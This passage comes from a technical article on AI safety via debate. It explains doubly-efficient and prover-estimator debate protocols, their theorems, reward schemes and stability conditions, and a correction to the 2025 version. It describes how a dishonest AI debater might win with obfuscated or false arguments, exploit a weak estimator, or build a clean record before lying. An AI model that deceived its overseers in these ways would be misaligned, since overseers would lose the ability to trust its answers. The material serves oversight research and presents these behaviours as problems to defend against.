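The researchers also wrote a version of Theorem 6.2 in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, called the theorem "fairly simple" and the paper "just a baby step". The team formalised the theorem mainly to learn Lean, but the work also gave them definitions to reuse when formalising later results.

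The Lean proof uses different constants from the printed protocol, and the paper advises unsure readers to trust the Lean ones. The figure of 20 million therefore applies only to the protocol as printed, and another proof of the same theorem can give a different number. The guaranteed success rate is 3/5 in both. When a mathematician asked about that fraction, Irving replied that all that matters is that it is above 1/2.

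According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the documentation for the code, the Lean version covers correctness and the number of oracle queries, but not memory or other computing time. The Lean theorem is slightly stronger than the paper's in one respect, because it requires the Lipschitz condition only for the question under debate and not for all questions. The Lean version also takes the coin tosses from an outside source of randomness, so the computer did not check the procedure in which copies of the debaters name numbers.

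### When Alice must find the argument herself

In the caffeine example, the researcher supplied the plan. Theorems 7.1 and 7.2 cover the more ambitious case in which the researcher asks only whether caffeine improves learning, and Alice has to come up with a plan, justify it and carry it out. The plan and its justification form a witness, the written proof used to check a "yes" answer to a problem in the class NP. The debaters now argue about a two-instruction program that checks that every step of the plan is clearly justified, then executes the plan.

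Theorem 7.1 applies the full-transcript protocol to this program, and Theorem 7.2 applies the version for varying judgements. Both require essentially the same resources as before. If no good witness exists, an honest Bob can defeat any that Alice invents. If one exists, an honest Alice wins once she has it, but the resource count excludes the work of finding it. An Alice who knows the right answer but cannot produce an argument that people would accept is not guaranteed to win.

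Theorem 7.2 covers problems in MA, the version of NP with a randomised checker, when that checker can consult human judgement and is *K*-Lipschitz. Barnes and Christiano argued in 2020 that debaters with limited computing power could not establish anything beyond MA. The 2023 theorems also stay within MA, but they let a person check a single step instead of reading the whole argument.

### The cost of writing everything out

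All these protocols except halving require Alice to produce a transcript in which people could judge every step, and even in halving she has to carry out every step of such a computation. One might object that some AI reasoning can't be broken down this way. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* replies with the extended Church–Turing thesis, the hypothesis that a standard computer can simulate any physical computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and AI reasoning are both computations, so a version of the AI's reasoning made of steps people could judge should be at most polynomially longer than the original.

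But a polynomial slowdown can still be far too large. Squaring the number of steps, for example, turns a million into a trillion. The post describes a hypothetical language model that has learned a quick rule of thumb from its training data, where justifying the rule to a person would take about as many steps as there are items in that data. The model can apply the rule in moments, but it could never write out the justification. A guarantee that honest play takes little more than *T* steps is then useless, because *T* is the length of the justification.

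To analyse such cases, the post adds a second oracle, which represents what the debaters know from experience. This oracle can answer some questions that people can't, and each of its answers can be expanded into a longer series of steps that people can judge. Either oracle may reply "I don't know".

Recursive debate would make this computationally feasible by expanding only the steps that Bob disputes, but it fails on obfuscated arguments. When the second oracle answers "I don't know", Bob may be unable to tell which of Alice's assertions is false. The 2023 protocols avoid this problem only by giving up this kind of recursion.

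How much this matters depends on the task. An AI system that carries out the caffeine plan can record why it included or excluded each study, perhaps in a few thousand pages, but a physicist's trained intuition leaves no such record.

### Questions the authors left open

Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether some intermediate model would let the honest side win efficiently without a full transcript that people could check. They also ask whether the debaters could rely on an approximately correct model of human judgement, since assuming near-perfect predictions may overestimate AI systems.

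Other open problems concern the judge. Theorem 6.2 allows people's answers to vary but treats the overall pattern of answers as correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether debate could still work despite arbitrary errors on a small set of questions, or on a set chosen at random. In the published version, they also ask for a way to distinguish questions on which people differ from those on which the judge lacks knowledge, since a 50 per cent probability can mean either.

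*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) objects to debate more generally because it assumes two models of equal ability, one of which is truthful. The objection about equal ability has little force against doubly-efficient debate, where the honest side can win against a far more powerful opponent if it can run slightly more than *T* steps. The objection about truthfulness is more serious, because the theorems show that an honest strategy exists and wins, but not that training will produce a debater that uses it. The paper drops the second debater and develops interactive proofs with a single prover that still work when the computation relies on human judgement.

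Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras returned to the problem of recursion in 2025. In their next protocol, Bob estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true and no longer has to find the false one.

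## Prover-estimator debate: probabilities in place of refutations

In prover-estimator debate, Alice again splits a claim into subclaims, and the debate follows only one of them. Bob estimates the probability that each subclaim is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice can benefit from a false argument only by showing that his estimates are wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published the protocol in June 2025. The main theorem in that version contained an error, so this section uses the rules from the corrected version, dated 23 July 2026.

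Suppose Alice, the prover, submits code for review that puts all the logic for some task into one giant function. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) point out in *Prover-Estimator Debate* that such code is probably full of bugs, although even its author may not know where. In earlier recursive debates, Bob would lose because he could not name a faulty line. As the estimator, he can instead give low probabilities to Alice's claims about the code, and she gains nothing unless she can tell which of his doubts are misplaced. A careful Alice would supply so many tests that the code very likely works even if Bob doubts each test a little.

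### The rules

Before the debate, all parties agree on a rule for working out the answer to a claim from the answers to its subclaims. In the example used throughout this section, every claim splits into nine subclaims and is true if most of them are. There are three levels of splitting, so the complete tree ends in 9³ = 729 claims that a person can judge directly. The debate then runs as follows:

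1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a joint distribution over the subclaims' answers, meaning a probability for every possible combination of yes and no. Nine subclaims have 2⁹ = 512 combinations.
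4. The system draws one combination at random from Bob's distribution and applies the agreed rule to it. Alice's reward depends on how the result compares with the probability Bob gave earlier.
5. Alice picks one subclaim to continue with. Bob is held to the probability that his distribution gave it, and steps 2 to 5 repeat.
6. After the last split, the judge decides whether the one remaining claim is true.

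The final claim concerns a small piece of the evidence behind Alice's answer. A copy of Alice that has not seen the debate provides that piece, and the judge evaluates it. As with cross-examination, this prevents Alice from changing the evidence to suit how the debate went.

Bob gives a joint distribution because separate probabilities would make the risks of error look independent, which is the problem that Barnes and Christiano's conditioning rule addressed. If he thinks exactly one of nine subclaims is false but has no idea which, he would give each an 8 in 9 chance of being true. Multiplying those probabilities would give a 35 per cent chance that all nine are true, although he thinks this is impossible.

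In this protocol, Bob never makes arguments, and Alice controls the direction of the debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol lacks the 2018 game's exchange of argument and counterargument, and they hope that later protocols can combine the two approaches.

### Why the rewards grow

The rewards depend on a number ρ, which limits how much errors about the subclaims can affect the conclusion. If no subclaim's probability is wrong by more than *e*, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ*e*. For example, if a majority of nine true subclaims decides the conclusion, at least five must change to reverse it, so ρ is 9/5, or 1.8.

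Let *s* stand for what Alice says about Bob's probability: +1 for too low, −1 for too high and 0 for about right. Let *p* be that probability, and let *m* be the result of applying the agreed rule to the combination drawn in step 4, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The rounds count down from *k* = *d*, the number of levels, to *k* = 1. In round *k*, Alice receives

*s* × (*m* − *p*) / ρᵏ.

Alice also receives an opening reward of 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ if a yes or no drawn at random with Bob's opening probability matches her answer. In the final round she receives *s* × (*v* − *p*), where *v* is the judge's verdict. Bob's payoff is always the negative of Alice's, so the game is zero-sum. The table gives the amounts for three levels and ρ = 1.8.

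| Stage | What Alice is paid for | Largest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Agreement between her answer and Bob's opening probability | 0.095 |
| First split | The direction in which Bob's new figures depart from his old one | 0.171 |
| Second split | The same | 0.309 |
| Third split | The same | 0.556 |
| Judge's decision | The direction in which Bob's last figure departs from the verdict | 1 |

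On average, *m* equals the probability that Bob's new distribution implies for the claim. Alice therefore gains from a split only if his new figures contradict his old one and she named the right direction. She loses if she names the wrong direction, and neither player gains or loses if she says "about right".

Suppose the answer to the question is yes and all nine subclaims are true at every split. If both debaters are honest, Bob gives every claim a probability of 1, so Alice receives the opening 0.095 and nothing afterwards.

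Bob could instead say that the original claim is certainly false, so that Alice loses her 0.095. She then says that his probability is too low. If he tells the truth about the nine subclaims, she gains 0.171, so his lie hurts him more than it helps. He can delay this loss by spreading his error across the subclaims, saying that five of the nine are false and that every set of five is equally likely. The majority is then false, as he claimed, and Alice gains nothing in this round. But he has given each true subclaim a probability of 4/9, so his error on whichever one she picks is 5/9, down from 1 on the original claim. If he does the same at the next two splits, his error shrinks to 0.309 and then to 0.171. The judge then decides, and Alice gains 0.171.

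Bob loses the same amount wherever he gives up the lie, because the stakes rise by a factor of 1.8 at every split while his error can shrink by no more than that factor. If every round had the same stakes, he would save more at the opening than he lost at the end, so he would benefit from lying. The proof that an honest Alice can always earn her reward generalises this calculation.

### One false subclaim among a hundred

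In the simplest obfuscated argument, Alice defends a false claim by splitting it once, into 100 subclaims that must all be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one subclaim is false, and neither debater has any idea which. Both know that the original claim is false, as Alice and Bob did in the debate about RSA-2048.

Bob gives the original claim a probability of 0, so Alice misses the opening reward. He then says that exactly one of the 100 subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be false. Every combination drawn from this distribution contains a false subclaim, so the agreed rule always returns "no", which matches his opening probability. Alice earns nothing from the split, whatever direction she names.

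She must now pick one subclaim for the judge to decide, and Bob has given each a probability of 99 per cent. The table shows what she can expect.

| Alice says Bob's 99 per cent is | Subclaim true (99 in 100) | Subclaim false (1 in 100) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | +0.01 | −0.99 | 0 |
| Too high | −0.01 | +0.99 | 0 |
| About right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Further splitting does not help her. If she divides her chosen subclaim into another 100 subclaims in the same way, Bob says there is a 1 in 100 chance that one of them is false, so he gives each only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false. If she had answered "no" at the start, she would have collected the opening reward.

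Bob is safe here only because Alice knows no more than he does. If she could narrow the flaw down to ten subclaims, she would pick one and say that 99 per cent was too high. The subclaim would be false one time in ten, so she would gain 0.09 on average. Bob therefore needs to use anything Alice knows about where the flaw is, without having to know where it is himself.

### Probabilities that Alice cannot tell from the truth

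The soundness proof makes this requirement precise with a concept that Dwork, Kim and colleagues introduced in *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020). They ask what it means for a prediction such as a 70 per cent chance of surviving five years to be correct, when each patient either survives or doesn't. They consider a predictor good enough if nobody with limited computing power could distinguish real outcomes from ones drawn at random from its predictions. For example, a medical board might receive patients' files with either the real outcomes or the drawn ones attached. If the board cannot tell which kind it has, it has no evidence against the predictor.

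Dwork and colleagues give an extreme example in which half of a population is certain to have an outcome and the other half is certain not to, but no efficient procedure can tell the two groups apart better than chance. A predictor that assigns everyone 50 per cent is wrong by 50 percentage points about every person. It is still the best possible predictor for anyone with limited computing power, because they cannot show that it is wrong.

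In debate, the files are Alice's subclaims, the predictor is Bob, and the board is Alice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider every test that a small circuit can carry out with a few queries to Alice. A test takes the subclaims, Bob's distribution over their answers, and one set of answers, and returns a number between −1 and 1. Bob's estimates are indistinguishable from the truth if, for every such test, the average result on the true answers differs by less than a small number δ from the average result on answers drawn from his distribution.

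Dwork and colleagues also show that passing tests that can see the predictions is closely equivalent to being calibrated within groups. In any group the tests can pick out, about 70 per cent of the cases given a probability of 70 per cent must come true. For Bob, this means roughly that Alice cannot recognise any kind of subclaim on which his probabilities are usually too high or usually too low.

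### How the proof builds Bob

The proof starts from a fixed strategy for Alice and improves Bob step by step:

1. Begin with a Bob who gives all 2^*q* combinations of answers to the *q* subclaims the same probability.
2. Look for a test that tells his estimates from the truth by at least δ.
3. If there is one, move his probabilities a little in the direction that the test shows to be missing, then adjust them so that they again add up to 1.
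4. Repeat until no such test remains.

This is a form of online gradient descent, a standard method for making a series of decisions when the penalty for each becomes known only afterwards. After each penalty, the method moves the decision a small step in the direction that would have reduced that penalty. According to *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), the total penalty over *T* steps exceeds that of the best single decision repeated at every step by at most an amount proportional to √*T*, even if each penalty is unrelated to earlier ones.

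Bob's penalty at each step is the amount by which the test caught him. He would never incur a penalty if he gave the true answers, so his average penalty over *T* corrections must fall in proportion to 1/√*T*. But the procedure makes a correction only when some test catches Bob by at least δ, so the average can never be below δ. The procedure must therefore stop after at most about 9 × 2^*q*/δ² corrections. For nine subclaims and δ = 0.01, that is about 46 million.

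The finished Bob is a circuit that starts from equal probabilities and applies the stored corrections one after another. Its size is

O(*q* · 2^(3*q*) · *n* · *d*² / η²),

where *n* is the length of the question, η is the total error allowed over the whole debate, and the O means that constant factors are left out. One factor of 2^*q* comes from the number of corrections, and another from applying each correction to every combination of answers. The proof allows a third for writing out the complete distribution. The tests themselves have a size of about *qn*. The remaining factor, *d*²/η², arises because the allowed error has to cover every round.

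Nobody can run this procedure in practice. Step 2 checks whether a test catches Bob, which requires the true answers to the subclaims, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that these are available only with exponential computing power. The proof therefore shows that a Bob of this size exists but gives no practical way to construct him. Training would have to find him, or an equally good estimator, by other means.

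In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Jacob Pfau asked Barnes whether this kind of existence result might be "too weak to be practically relevant". Barnes did not answer that question, saying her doubts were about something else. She said one could always get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and she did not think the new protocol solved her original examples, in which honest arguments looked the same as dishonest ones.

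### From good estimates to small rewards

The remaining step is to show that this Bob keeps a dishonest Alice's rewards low. The opening reward depends on how often a draw from Bob's probability agrees with Alice's answer. The draw must agree with her answer almost exactly as often as the truth does, because otherwise comparing it with her answer would distinguish Bob's draws from the truth. If she answers 90 per cent of questions correctly, she collects the opening reward about 90 per cent of the time.

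In later rounds, Alice is rewarded for predicting how Bob's new figures differ from his old one. Replacing the combination drawn from his new distribution with the true answers changes her average reward by less than δ, since his new figures are indistinguishable from the truth. The agreed rule then gives the correct answer to the current claim, so her reward depends on whether she can tell in which direction Bob's old figure was wrong. If she could do that well enough to average a reward of δ, her choice of subclaim and direction would have been a test that distinguished his figures from the truth in the previous round. Her average reward in each of these rounds is therefore less than 2δ, and the proof sets δ low enough that the sum of these rewards and the opening error is at most η.

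### Theorem 6.1

The theorem covers questions whose correct answer, whether yes or no, has a proof that could be checked in polynomial time with the help of human judgement. The proof may be far too long for a person to read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the proof splits into subclaims as described above, with *q* subclaims at each of *d* levels, and that questions come from a fixed distribution.

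*Completeness.* Suppose that, on all but a small fraction γ of questions, some strategy available to Alice answers every subclaim correctly, and that the resulting argument is stable with parameter ρ on all but a fraction γ. Then Alice has a strategy that earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average against every strategy of Bob's, on all but a fraction 2γ of questions.

*Soundness.* For every strategy available to Alice, there is a Bob of the size given above who holds her average reward to at most

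(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η.

Soundness requires no assumption about stability or about what Alice can answer. The limit on her reward holds even if she splits her claims into subclaims that nobody can settle. The important comparison is between an honest Alice and a dishonest one. Bob loses a little even when he plays perfectly, because an honest Alice always collects the opening reward.

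In the example with nine subclaims and three levels, an honest Alice earns about 0.095 per question. If she lies on one question in ten, she earns at most 0.9 × 0.095 + η, or about 0.086 + η. The difference between 0.095 and 0.086 is less than 0.01, and η must be smaller than this difference to guarantee that Alice earns more by being honest.

This makes the guaranteed Bob enormous. For *q* = 9, the factor 2^(3*q*) is 2²⁷, or about 134 million. With η just below 0.0095, the whole expression is about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ times the length of the question, ignoring constants, and each gate may require running Alice once. The complete tree has only 729 endpoints, so having people check them all would take far less work.

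The formula is an upper limit, and a trained Bob might need much less. It is meant for deep trees with few subclaims per split, since the number of endpoints grows as *q*ᵈ. The bound on Bob's size also grows with depth, because η has to shrink along with Alice's reward. Each extra level multiplies the bound by slightly more than ρ² and the number of endpoints by *q*. In the example these factors are about 3.24 and 9, so a deep enough tree would favour debate. With ρ = 4, however, each split would need more than 16 subclaims before the bound grew more slowly than the tree, and 2^(3*q*) would then be at least 2⁵¹, or about 2 × 10¹⁵. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how small Bob could be when ρ is constant.

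### Theorem 6.2 and what the equilibrium guarantees

The second theorem uses these two guarantees to bound how often Alice is wrong at equilibrium. For any small ε, it sets η = ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ and assumes that Alice can answer the subclaims on all but at most a fraction η of questions, and that her arguments are stable on all but at most a fraction η. Alice is the leader and Bob the follower, and their strategies form an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium if neither could gain as much as η by deviating. In every such equilibrium, Alice answers a random question correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε.

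The proof compares Alice's reward at equilibrium with the reward she could get by being honest. If she lies on a fraction γ of questions, Bob's best reply limits her reward to about (1 − γ)/ρᵈ⁺¹. She could get nearly 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ by being honest, so γ cannot be large at equilibrium. Of the five ε's, two allow for questions on which the assumptions fail, one for Bob's error η, and two for the equilibrium being only approximate.

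The conditions are demanding when the reward is small. In the example, guaranteeing more than 90 per cent correct answers requires ε = 0.02. Each assumption may then fail on at most about 0.19 per cent of questions, and training must bring both debaters within about 0.0019 of their best possible payoff. With ten levels instead of three, each assumption could fail on only about 3 in 100,000 questions.

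The theorem guarantees honesty only on average over the distribution of questions. If Alice answers 99 per cent of them correctly, the remaining 1 per cent could include every question on some rare but important subject. A high reward in one debate does not prove that her answer is right, because the reward is random and only correlated with correctness. Li and colleagues agree that the average guarantee is enough to make debaters honest on all but a small fraction of questions if training maximises their expected reward. The theorem also covers only Alice's opening answer, so it does not show that every subclaim she makes at equilibrium is honest.

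Alice can lead because her honest strategy earns its reward against any Bob, however powerful. Bob has to follow because the tests that shape his estimates use her strategy, and the proof averages the test results over the subclaims she produces.

For example, suppose Alice defends her code by describing test results, and Bob has learned to estimate how reliable such descriptions are. If she switches to arguments about the program's design, his estimates may be wrong in ways she can recognise. Another Bob can answer the new Alice, but his estimates may be quite different. Li and colleagues say this dependence on Alice's strategy may be complicated, and they consider it a serious weakness of the guarantee.

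### What Alice and Bob must know

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument provable if a single strategy available to Alice can answer the original question, every subclaim in the tree, and every question about the evidence at the bottom. They take this to mean that the AI system knows the answer, since it could answer any part of the argument if asked. For example, Alice can give a provable argument that RSA-2048 is composite based on a primality test. An argument that goes through ranges of possible factors is not provable, because she cannot say which ranges contain a factor.

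The assumption excludes answers that Alice knows but cannot break down into parts she also knows, such as those that rest on a physicist's trained intuition. For these answers, the theorem does not guarantee her reward, even though they are correct.

Without the provability assumption, the requirement that arguments be stable would be almost empty, as Irving explained in the comments. The algebra behind IP = PSPACE can rewrite a computation as a polynomial, whose many values would supply enough independent evidence to build a stable argument. But a debater with limited computing power could not work out those values, so it could not make the argument in practice. Theorem 6.1 needs provability only for completeness, while Theorem 6.2 assumes it throughout, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues attribute to how they set up the definitions.

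Bob must also have access to whatever Alice knows. In the theorem, he has it because his circuit may query Alice's strategy at any gate. Irving told a reader of the 2025 post that, in practice, the two would be the same model or very similar ones, and that developers could let Bob see Alice's reasoning or context. Irving accepted that the guarantee would fail if Alice were a much stronger or very different model.

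### Advice for training

Brown-Cohen and Irving say that following the rules to the letter may be too restrictive for a working training method, and they recommend keeping the main features. Alice should both split the claims and choose which one to pursue next, while Bob should only have to express reasonable uncertainty about where a mistake might be. Alice should be rewarded in each round for predicting the direction of Bob's inconsistencies, and the judge should check Bob's estimate at the end.

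The two debaters should therefore have different jobs, whereas in many earlier experiments they differed only in who spoke first. The estimates could come from a language model's probabilities for the words "yes" and "no", or from asking it the same question many times and counting the answers. One suggestion is to have both models read an argument step by step, say whether each claim seems true, and compare their probabilities.

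Since Alice is the leader, developers should update Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she always learns from debates against close to his best reply. Otherwise she may learn that lying is rewarded. For instance, if Bob had learned only to agree with her, she would get the opening reward of 0.095 on every question she lied about, the same as for honesty.

The rewards should give training a usable signal fairly quickly. If Bob had to pick subclaims at random in the example, and each false claim rested on a single false subclaim, he would need 9³ = 729 debates on average to expose one flaw. With the new rewards, the difference in reward between honesty and lying shrinks by a factor proportional to ρᵈ, which is only about 6 for d = 3 levels and ρ = 1.8.

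Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that developers can tell from Alice's average reward whether training has worked. If she cannot find stable arguments made of claims she can answer, her reward will fall below a known threshold. This check depends on Bob being a strong estimator, because a high reward against a weak Bob may mean that he has stopped noticing her lies. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained agents to play prover-estimator games, and the agents settled into degenerate strategies, some of which exploited the estimator's weaknesses.

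## Stability: which true arguments an honest prover can win with

Under Theorem 6.1, the protocol discourages dishonesty even when arguments are unstable, but it guarantees an honest Alice her reward only if her argument is stable. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore say that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. Its usefulness depends on which true claims have stable arguments.

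### Votes and chains

A split is ρ-stable if, for every *e*, errors of at most *e* in Bob's marginal probabilities for the subclaims make the conclusion wrong with probability at most ρ*e*. A subclaim's marginal probability is its overall chance of being true under Bob's joint distribution. Bob may correlate his errors in any way, for example by making many true subclaims false together.

Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 studies support it, and 66 do. To reverse the majority, Bob must make at least 17 of those 66 come out false. If his error on each is at most *e*, then on average at most 66*e* of them come out false, so the probability that 17 or more do is at most 66*e*/17. He can reach this limit by picking 17 of the 66 at random and making them all come out false at once. The vote therefore has ρ = 66/17, or about 3.9. The same calculation gives ρ for other vote counts.

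| Studies in favour, out of 99 | Studies Bob must reverse | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 |

With 50 studies in favour, one misjudged study changes the conclusion. Li and colleagues think it natural to rule out arguments this fragile when each study calls for fuzzy human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare stability to sensitivity analysis in a meta-analysis, where researchers drop one study at a time to see how much the result changes.

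In a chain, the conclusion is true only if every step is. Suppose all 50 steps of a chain are true. Bob can say that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. His error on each step is only 0.02, but his claim implies that the conclusion is certainly false, so ρ is 50. In general, a true chain has ρ equal to its number of steps.

A false chain is much more stable. If step 17 fails, Bob can make the conclusion come out true only by making step 17 come out true, which happens with probability at most *e*, so ρ is 1. Alice can therefore safely argue that a long contract is defective because one clause is bad, but she has a much harder time arguing that the contract is sound because every clause is.

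### Why honesty pays when the argument is stable

Bob's error on the claim discussed in round *k* is *e*ₖ. His error on the original question is *e*_*d*, where *d* is the number of levels, and his error on the last claim, which the judge decides, is *e*₀. An honest Alice gives the right answer to the question, correctly says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low whenever it is off, and always continues with the subclaim on which his error is largest. Bob's error on every other subclaim in round *k* is then at most *e*ₖ₋₁.

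By stability, Bob's new figures imply a probability for the current claim that is wrong by at most ρ*e*ₖ₋₁. His old figure was wrong by *e*ₖ. Alice's average reward in round *k* is therefore at least

(*e*ₖ − ρ*e*ₖ₋₁) / ρᵏ = *e*ₖ/ρᵏ − *e*ₖ₋₁/ρᵏ⁻¹.

This can be negative, because Bob gains when his new figures are further from the truth than his old one. But whatever he gains this way, he must pay back later. The term subtracted in one round is the same as the term added in the next, so when the rounds are added together everything cancels except

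*e*_*d*/ρᵈ − *e*₀.

At the end, the judge's verdict pays Alice exactly *e*₀, which cancels the last term. She also collects the opening reward of 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ with probability 1 − *e*_*d*. Her total is at least

(1 − *e*_*d*)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + *e*_*d*/ρᵈ = (1 + (ρ − 1)*e*_*d*) / ρᵈ⁺¹.

If Bob's opening estimate is right, Alice earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. If the estimate is wrong and ρ is above 1, she earns more, so Bob does worse by lying in his opening estimate. With three levels of votes like the one on 66 studies, Alice earns about 0.0044 when Bob opens truthfully and at least 0.0171 when he says the true claim is certainly false.

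The proof fails if the argument is less stable than the protocol assumes. Developers choose ρ in advance, because it sets the rewards. Suppose they choose ρ = 4, and Alice defends a true claim by splitting it once into the 50-step chain. The opening reward is 1/4², or 0.0625. Bob says the claim is certainly false, so Alice misses the reward. He then says that exactly one step is false, which is consistent with his opening estimate, so she earns nothing from the split. She picks a step to which he gave 98 per cent, the judge finds it true, and she gains 0.02. Alice has told the truth throughout but earned less than a third of the guaranteed 0.0625. Developers who took 0.0625 as the sign of successful training would reject her correct argument.

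Setting ρ to 50 restores the guarantee but cuts the opening reward to 1/2,500. With more levels, the reward for defending a chain shrinks as fast as the number of endpoints grows, so debate has no advantage over checking the endpoints at random. For three levels of 99 steps each, an honest Alice can count on only about 1/100,000,000 of a point, compared with 0.0044 for three levels of votes.

### Mathematical proofs

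A mathematical proof is a chain, since one wrong step can invalidate it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check mathematical subclaims. If Alice writes a 1,000-step proof in a language such as Lean, the computer can check all of it, and the debate can treat the proof as a single subclaim. Bob then has no reason to spread his doubts over 1,000 steps.

A person still has to judge whether the formal statement means the same as the claim in the debate, but that is usually a much smaller question, and Alice can defend it separately. The suggestion does not help with chains of ordinary judgement whose steps nobody can write in a formal language, such as the explanations in the physics trials. Alice needs an argument with a different structure for these. In the code-review example, she could run many different tests on the program instead of arguing that each line is correct.

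### The first version and its correction

The June 2025 version used conditional probabilities where the corrected version uses marginal ones. For each subclaim in order, Bob gave the probability that it was true given the answers already drawn for the earlier ones, and the system then drew an answer. After all the draws, Alice picked a subclaim, and the protocol held Bob to the conditional probability he had given for it.

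The flaw in this rule appears in the argument with one false subclaim among 100, where Bob treats each as equally likely to be the false one. Suppose the draws make the first 79 subclaims true and the 80th false. Before the 80th draw, Bob still had 21 candidates for the false subclaim, so he gave the 80th a 1 in 21 chance of being false, or about a 95 per cent chance of being true. But the 79 answers came from his own distribution and are not evidence about the facts, so the real chance that the 80th is false is still 1 in 100. Alice picks the 80th subclaim, says that Bob's 95 per cent is too low, and gains 0.038 on average.

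If she always picks the subclaim drawn as false, she gains about 0.042 on average over all the draws. Under that version's settings, this is more than ten times the opening reward for an honest answer in a debate with one split. She can therefore gain from a false argument without knowing anything about where its flaw is. If the protocol instead holds Bob to his marginal probability of 99 per cent, she gains nothing.

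This correction makes the stability condition more demanding. The first version considered only distributions in which Bob's conditional error on each subclaim was small whatever the earlier answers were, which prevents his errors from clustering. The corrected version limits only his marginal errors, so the condition must also cover distributions in which his errors cluster.

In the vote on 99 studies, suppose Bob's error on each is at most 0.1. If this limit applies to his conditional probabilities, the worst he can do is make each of the 66 supporting studies come out false 10 per cent of the time, independently of the rest. On average 6.6 come out false, and the 17 or more needed to flip the majority come out false only about 0.02 per cent of the time. If the limit applies to his marginal probabilities, he can make a random group of 17 come out false together about 39 per cent of the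 time and none the rest of the time. Each study still comes out false only 10 per cent of the time, but the majority flips almost 2,000 times as often.

The table compares the two versions' theorems. Here *n* is the length of the question, *q* is the number of subclaims per split and η is the total error Bob is allowed. In the first version, ε is both the limit on conditional errors and the quantity in the equilibrium theorem.

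| | June 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that stability limits | Conditional, all below ε | Marginal, of any size |
| Allowed effect on the conclusion | Less than ρε, with ρ below 1 | At most ρ*e*, with ρ of 1 or more |
| Growth in rewards per level | 4/(ε(1 − ρ)) | ρ |
| Honest Alice's guaranteed reward | (1 − ε)/*n* | 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ |
| Size of Bob, ignoring constants | *q* · 2^(2*q*) · *n* · *d*² / η² | *q* · 2^(3*q*) · *n* · *d*² / η² |
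| Share of correct answers at equilibrium | Above 1 − 4ε | Above 1 − 5ε |
| Method for making arguments stable | Majority votes | None |

The first version appeared to show that a tree with *n*ᶜ endpoints needed only about *n* debates before training received a useful signal. For a question of length 1,000 and an argument of a billion steps, that would have been about 1,000 debates. The corrected theorem does not guarantee this reduction in general, because its size depends on how much smaller ρ is than *q* in the arguments Alice can find.

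### Making an argument stable by voting

Theorem 8.3 in the first version also gave a way to turn a chain into a stable argument. It adapted John von Neumann's 1956 method for building reliable circuits from unreliable parts. Alice replaces each human judgement with a majority vote over several independent pieces of evidence, then adds more votes at every level of the tree.

For example, take a chain of ten true steps. If Bob can make each step come out false 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, he can make the conclusion come out false about 65 per cent of the time. Suppose Alice instead supports each step with 15 pieces of evidence, all pointing the right way. Bob must make at least eight of the 15 come out false to overturn a step. If his errors are independent at the same rate, he overturns any given step about 0.003 per cent of the time, and at least one of the ten about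 0.03 per cent of the time.

The method needs fresh evidence at each level of voting, so three levels with 15 votes each would need 15³ = 3,375 independent pieces for every judgement in the original argument. Few questions outside mathematics or large data sets are likely to have that much evidence.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues left this method out of the corrected version. Voting would make the chain less stable under the new definition, because Bob can now correlate his errors. He picks one of the ten steps and makes eight of its 15 pieces of evidence false together. Voting therefore raises the chain's ρ from 10 to 10 × 15/8, or 18.75.

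Even under the old definition, the method worked only if the pieces of evidence were independent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues said in the first version that no questions to the human-judgement oracle could establish this. They also noted that the method made independence matter for safety. If the evidence shared a flaw, the vote could differ from the original judgement, and the debate would reward the wrong answer.

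A 2026 post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, works out the effect of a shared flaw. Suppose every piece of evidence relies on the same source, which is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Each piece still has an error rate of 10 per cent, so checking them one at a time reveals nothing unusual. But the pieces all fail together, so the vote is wrong 10 per cent of the time however many pieces it has. With the same error rate for each piece, a flaw that makes a random eight of 15 pieces wrong could overturn the vote up to 18.75 per cent of the time. That is more often than when all the pieces fail together, which the post presents as the worst case.

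If the errors in any two pieces of evidence have a correlation of only 0.01, even an unlimited number of pieces gives no more precision than 100 independent ones. Correlated errors are likely to affect many parts of an argument at once if one model, or a family of similar models, supplies all the evidence.

The post suggests estimating these correlations from many earlier debates with the same prover, and distrusting votes when the correlation is too high. It acknowledges that a patient dishonest prover could first build a clean record. Another suggestion is to let the debaters argue about whether the evidence is independent, but that argument would need its own evidence.

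The corrected version still requires understanding how pieces of evidence are related, because it assumes that the agreed rule gives the right answer whenever the answers to the subclaims are right. If 66 studies report an effect but all used the same faulty data set, the rule "believe what most studies report" gives the wrong answer even though the vote is quite stable. The debaters and the judge have to notice such shared flaws when they agree on the rule.

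### Barnes's objection

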